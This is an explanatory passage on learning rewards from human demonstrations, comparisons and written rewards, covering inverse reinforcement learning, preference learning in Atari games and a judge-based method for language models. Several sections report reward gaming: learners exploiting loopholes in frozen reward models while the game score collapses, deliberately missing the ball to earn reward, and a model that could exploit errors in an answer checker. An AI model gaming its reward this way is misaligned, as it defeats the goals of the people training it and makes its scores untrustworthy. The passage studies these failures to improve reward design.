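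Benchmark scores may not reveal such gaming if they come from the same checker as the reward. In Limozin and colleagues' experiments, Math-Verify filtered the demonstrations, supplied the reward and scored the final tests. A model that learned to exploit an error in Math-Verify would therefore have scored higher on the tests too.

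## Learning the reward from people instead of fixing it in advance

Game scores, success detectors and answer checkers define success before training starts, but for many tasks nobody has a definition. No program reliably grades poems, and an engineer may not know how to turn "set the mug down gently" into a formula. She can keep the recordings, drop the predefined reward and let an algorithm infer a reward from what people do or prefer. The teacher then no longer has to agree with a written reward, but the algorithm needs a model of how people's choices reflect their aims.

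### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose the teacher can put a mug down slowly or quickly and always does it slowly. If she always takes the action with the highest reward, the recordings show only that slow placement earns at least as much reward as fast placement.

| Reward for slow | Reward for fast | Fits the recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | Yes |
| 101 | 100 | Yes |
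| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | No |

A reward of zero everywhere fits her demonstrations because it makes every action optimal, so it would fit equally well if she had thrown the mugs. Martin explains in a university lecture that a constant reward is consistent with any policy, and that multiplying a reward by five doesn't change the behaviour it explains. More recordings of slow placements would not distinguish between the first four rewards, since all four are consistent with them.

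*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. In tasks with several steps, adding potential-based shaping to any reward in this set produces another reward in the set, because such shaping does not change which policies are optimal.

### Inferring aims from choices

To narrow the set down, many algorithms assume that people sometimes choose worse actions, but that better actions are exponentially more likely:

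π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

In this Boltzmann model, α sets how random the choices are, and Q is calculated assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. If the teacher places 95 mugs out of 100 slowly, the odds are 19 to 1, so slow placement must be worth α · log 19, or about 2.9α, more than fast placement. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because it predicts 50 slow placements out of 100.

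The same calculation applies to the teacher with the cup. The written reward gave 14 points to the short path past the vase and 10 to the long one, but she took the long path 95 times out of 100. With α = 1, the long path must be worth 2.9 points more than the short one. The algorithm infers that the short path carries a penalty of about 6.9 points that the written reward omits, and the robot keeps away from the vase. The algorithm would infer the same penalty if she had never noticed the short path, because the model assumes she knows about both paths.

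### When the model of choice is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far people can depart from such a model before the inferred reward becomes misleading, even with unlimited data. They proved that an algorithm tolerates no departure if it assumes people always act optimally. If it assumes the Boltzmann model instead, the inferred reward still has the same optimal policies as the true one, provided people take the best action most often in every state and every other action occasionally. A teacher who doesn't know about the short path doesn't meet this condition.

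Ranking all policies correctly, including mediocre ones, is more demanding. The Boltzmann model then tolerates only a wrong value of α, which scales every difference in reward by the same factor. A third common model, which assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on that bonus.

None of the three tolerates an error in the discount factor. Suppose the algorithm assumes 0.99 but the teacher's is really 0.98. The algorithm can add the shaping reward 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ without changing the behaviour it predicts, so the recordings cannot rule this addition out. With the teacher's own discount factor, the addition splits into two parts:

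0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless shaping, but the remainder is a real reward for reaching s′. If Φ is 1,000 beside the vase, the robot earns 10 points each time it goes there. Guo and colleagues deliberately used such a remainder to guide a learner along a demonstrated path. Here the remainder is accidental, and because Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a large reward.

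Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, though they had presumed in 2022 that it would give one. They measured the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, the difference is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5. The same is true of errors about how the environment responds to actions.

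Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter just as much. With α = 1, a reward of 0.001 for slow placement and 0 for fast predicts slow placement 50.025% of the time, and swapping the two values lowers this to 49.975%. Telling the two rewards apart would take millions of recordings, even though they favour opposite actions. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness.

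These results concern what can be guaranteed, not what usually happens. Algorithms that consider fewer candidate rewards may avoid some failures, as long as the true reward is among the candidates. A wrong reward may also do little harm if the robot only has to reproduce the teacher's behaviour in the same room. It matters more when the robot optimises the reward somewhere new, and Skalse and Abate show that the standard models cannot guarantee a correct reward there, even if they describe the teacher perfectly.

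Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate the reward from the model of how people choose when both are learned from the same recordings. Other evidence of what people want is therefore valuable.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

People can often judge behaviour that they could not produce themselves. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore combined recordings of play with comparisons between short clips. Training went as follows:

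1. The learner imitates the recordings, using DQfD's pretraining and its margin loss.
2. It plays the game, and a program cuts random clips from its play. Each clip has 25 steps and lasts about 1.7 seconds.
3. An annotator compares two clips and marks one as better or both as equal. If the clips are impossible to compare, the pair is thrown away.
4. A neural network called the reward model learns from these labels to predict a reward for each screen.
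5. After a second round of pretraining, now with predicted rewards, the learner practises with DQfD for 100,000 steps. The annotator then labels new clips, the reward model trains again, and the cycle repeats 500 times.

Ibarz and colleagues blacked out the score on the screen so that neither network could read it. The reward model uses the same exponential rule as before, applied to clips instead of actions. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in two clips, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first is

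P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training minimises the sum over all labelled pairs of

−μ₁ · log P₁ − μ₂ · log P₂

where P₂ = 1 − P₁. The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the annotator prefers the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Suppose the predicted sums are 2 and 1, so P₁ is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator prefers the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second, in which case training lowers the predicted rewards in the first clip and raises those in the second. To allow for careless labels, Ibarz and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time.

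The full schedule had 6,800 labels for each game, 500 of them before practice began. In most experiments the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score, which made it possible to run many experiments. The table gives average scores with the full schedule and this artificial annotator, along with scores for DQfD trained on the game's own reward.

| Game | Teacher | Learned reward | Game's own reward |
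|---|---|---|---|
| *Beamrider* | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| *Breakout* | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| *Enduro* | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| *Hero* | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Pong* | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| *Q\*bert* | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The game's own reward worked better than the learned reward in seven of the nine games, but it covered every step of practice, while the labels covered less than 1%. Ibarz and colleagues count the agent's performance as superhuman in two games, *Pong* and *Enduro*. Its average score in *Breakout* was also above the teacher's, but results varied widely between runs.

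The paper's abstract reports that the method beat pure imitation in seven games, while the results section reports that it did so in every game except *Private Eye*, which makes eight. Part of the difference may come from the number of labels, because the discussion reports that about 1,000 comparisons were enough to win in seven games. In six games, the method won under every condition tested, so six is the safest count and eight the most favourable.

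### What the demonstrations saved, and where they did harm

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Labeling the full schedule of comparisons takes about nine hours at 750 labels an hour, while recording the demonstrations took 12 to 84 minutes of play per game. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the learner made no progress from comparisons alone. It never reached a reward, so the annotator had almost no basis for preferring one clip over another.

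Demonstrations hurt performance in *Enduro*, a racing game, because the teacher drove poorly and the margin loss kept pulling the learner towards her actions. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed that loss, scores rose in *Enduro* but fell in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The method therefore still needed a good teacher even without a predefined reward, because the margin loss trained the learner to imitate the demonstrations.

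Some runs also used the demonstrations to train the reward model. A program paired clips of the teacher's play with clips of the learner's early play and labelled the teacher's as better. This helped in the three games where rewards were hardest to find. It hurt in *Breakout*, where the teacher never used the best strategy, sending the ball through a gap so that it bounces behind the wall of bricks.

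Ibarz and colleagues also hired people with no experience of reinforcement learning to label clips. Their labels worked about as well as the program's in most games and better in *Beamrider*, but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. Between 5% and 10% of their labels were wrong. In tests with artificial errors, this error rate was harmless in most games but damaging in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

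Other labels were deliberate but led to unintended behavior. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learner sometimes gained reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit after the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they marked down clips in which the character died, and the learner became passive. In each case, the annotators meant their labels to guide the learner, but the reward model was trained as if those labels defined the goal.

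Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine collects divers and shoots enemies, the labels did not show how much more it was worth to bring the divers to the surface, and the learner never surfaced.

### Gaming a learned reward

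Ibarz and colleagues tested reward models from successful runs by freezing them and training new learners on them from scratch. The finished models did not help significantly in any game, although they should have made learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the learners exploited loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed.

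Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward gaming only when the labelling had stopped. With continued labelling, performance sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, but it recovered. When a learner exploits a loophole often, the behaviour appears in the clips, annotators mark it down and the reward model changes. This protection depends on annotators recognising bad behaviour in clips of under two seconds, but the program that labelled most of the clips could read the true score.

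### Treating a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence, applies the exponential model to the engineer who writes it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(U / α)

U is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the environment the engineer had in mind. A small α means she is good at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she wrote.

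Suppose a designer wrote the reward for carrying a cup with an empty room in mind. That reward produces the same behaviour there whether or not she cares about vases, so the robot can't infer from it whether she does. If the robot later encounters a vase, it should be uncertain whether the vase matters, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the worst plausible reward. The short path is worth 14 points if the vase doesn't matter and 9 if it does, while the long path is worth 10 either way. The robot takes the long path because its worst case is 10, compared with 9 for the short path.

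The method gives less protection if the vase was in the room all along and she forgot it. Suppose she could have written the reward with or without a penalty for the vase, α is 1 and the robot always takes the best path. If she cares about the vase, the true return is 10 with the penalty and 9 without it, so she leaves it out with probability 27%. If she doesn't care, the returns are 10 and 14, and the probability is 98%. A robot that began with even odds and sees a reward without the penalty now assigns only a 21% chance to the vase mattering.

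Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world where a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer's map contained no lava, but 5% of the test map did. In one version, the designer had not given the robot a way to identify lava. Robots that took the written reward literally often drove into lava, while those that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. Avoiding lava was much harder when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

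One version of the method keeps the calculation manageable by turning the written reward back into demonstrations. The robot works out the best behaviour on the designer's map, treats it as if a person had demonstrated it 1/α times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

A robot this cautious avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold. The original method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this assumption by allowing any set of possible true rewards for which Bayesian inference is practical, although the written reward is still a weighted sum.

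### Learning to reason without a checker

The same problem arises for language models when no program can check their answers. Good answers written by people are often plentiful, as on question-and-answer websites, but they come without a reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) infers one by training a single language model in two roles. As a writer, the model reasons about a question and answers it. As a judge, it is given its own answer alongside an expert's and must identify the expert's or declare a tie.

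The judge gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the writer gets 1 if the judge picks the writer's answer instead. Both get a partial reward for a tie. If the judge gets 0.55 for a tie, it does best to declare one unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The judge resembles the discriminator in Kang and colleagues' method, but it compares two answers and reasons before it decides.

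The comparison and the tie both help keep training stable. Once the writer is as good as the expert, a judge that is given one answer at a time can't tell their answers apart, so its rewards become random. The program also keeps old answers in a replay buffer so that the judge can still detect earlier faults. Without this buffer, accuracy on one set of maths problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning on the expert's answers.

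The table compares the method, RARO, with others that start from the same models. The Countdown task is to combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of general maths problems. The models have 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the other tasks.

| Training | Countdown | DeepMath | Poems that beat the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
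| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Reward for making the expert answer more probable | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO came close to the answer checker on Countdown but was about nine points behind on DeepMath, where the gap was similar with the smaller model. This may be because anyone can check a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic, but judging a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem, so a judge no stronger than the writer will miss many errors.

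The poetry result is the most relevant because poems have no checker. It is also the least certain, because GPT-5 compared the poems and Cai and colleagues report no human ratings in their main results. Even GPT-5 judged the expert's poem at least as good as the other poem in three out of four comparisons.

### Comparing learned and fixed rewards

Inferring a reward changes what people have to provide and what can go wrong. The table applies when demonstrations are available, although inverse reward design does not need them.

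| Source of the reward | Further human work | Room to surpass the teacher | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in advance | Writing and testing the reward | Large, by the written measure | The learner sacrifices what the reward omits |
| Demonstrations alone | Choosing a model of human choice | Limited to what the inferred reward gets right | Ignorance and habit look like aims |
| Demonstrations and comparisons | Up to about nine hours of labels per Atari game | Moderate; superhuman in two of nine games | Misleading labels, and loopholes once labelling stops |
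| A written reward treated as evidence | Writing the reward and recording where it was meant to apply | Large in familiar situations | Too much caution in unfamiliar ones |
| A judge trained on expert answers | None | Small | The judge cannot recognise a bad answer |

The last method leaves little room to improve on the expert because its judge is rewarded for recognising the expert's answers. If the writer's answers became noticeably better than the expert's, the judge could learn to spot the difference and the writer would lose reward. Learning from comparisons doesn't have this limit, since an annotator can prefer a clip that no expert could have recorded.

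A fixed reward is easier to reuse, and engineers can read it. They can calculate by hand that it scores a crash higher than a parked car, as Knox and colleagues did, whereas a reward model's scoring is spread over the weights of a neural network. Cai and colleagues' list of future work includes a judge whose rewards are easier to interpret.

A learned reward is still a proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as unknown and too complex to write down exactly, and treats a reward inferred through a model of choice as one of many possible approximations to it. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about proxies therefore applies to learned rewards too.

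For the kitchen robot, comparisons could capture preferences that the engineer could not write as a formula. Annotators shown two clips can choose the one in which the robot lowers the mug all the way to the rack over the one in which it drops the mug the last few centimetres.
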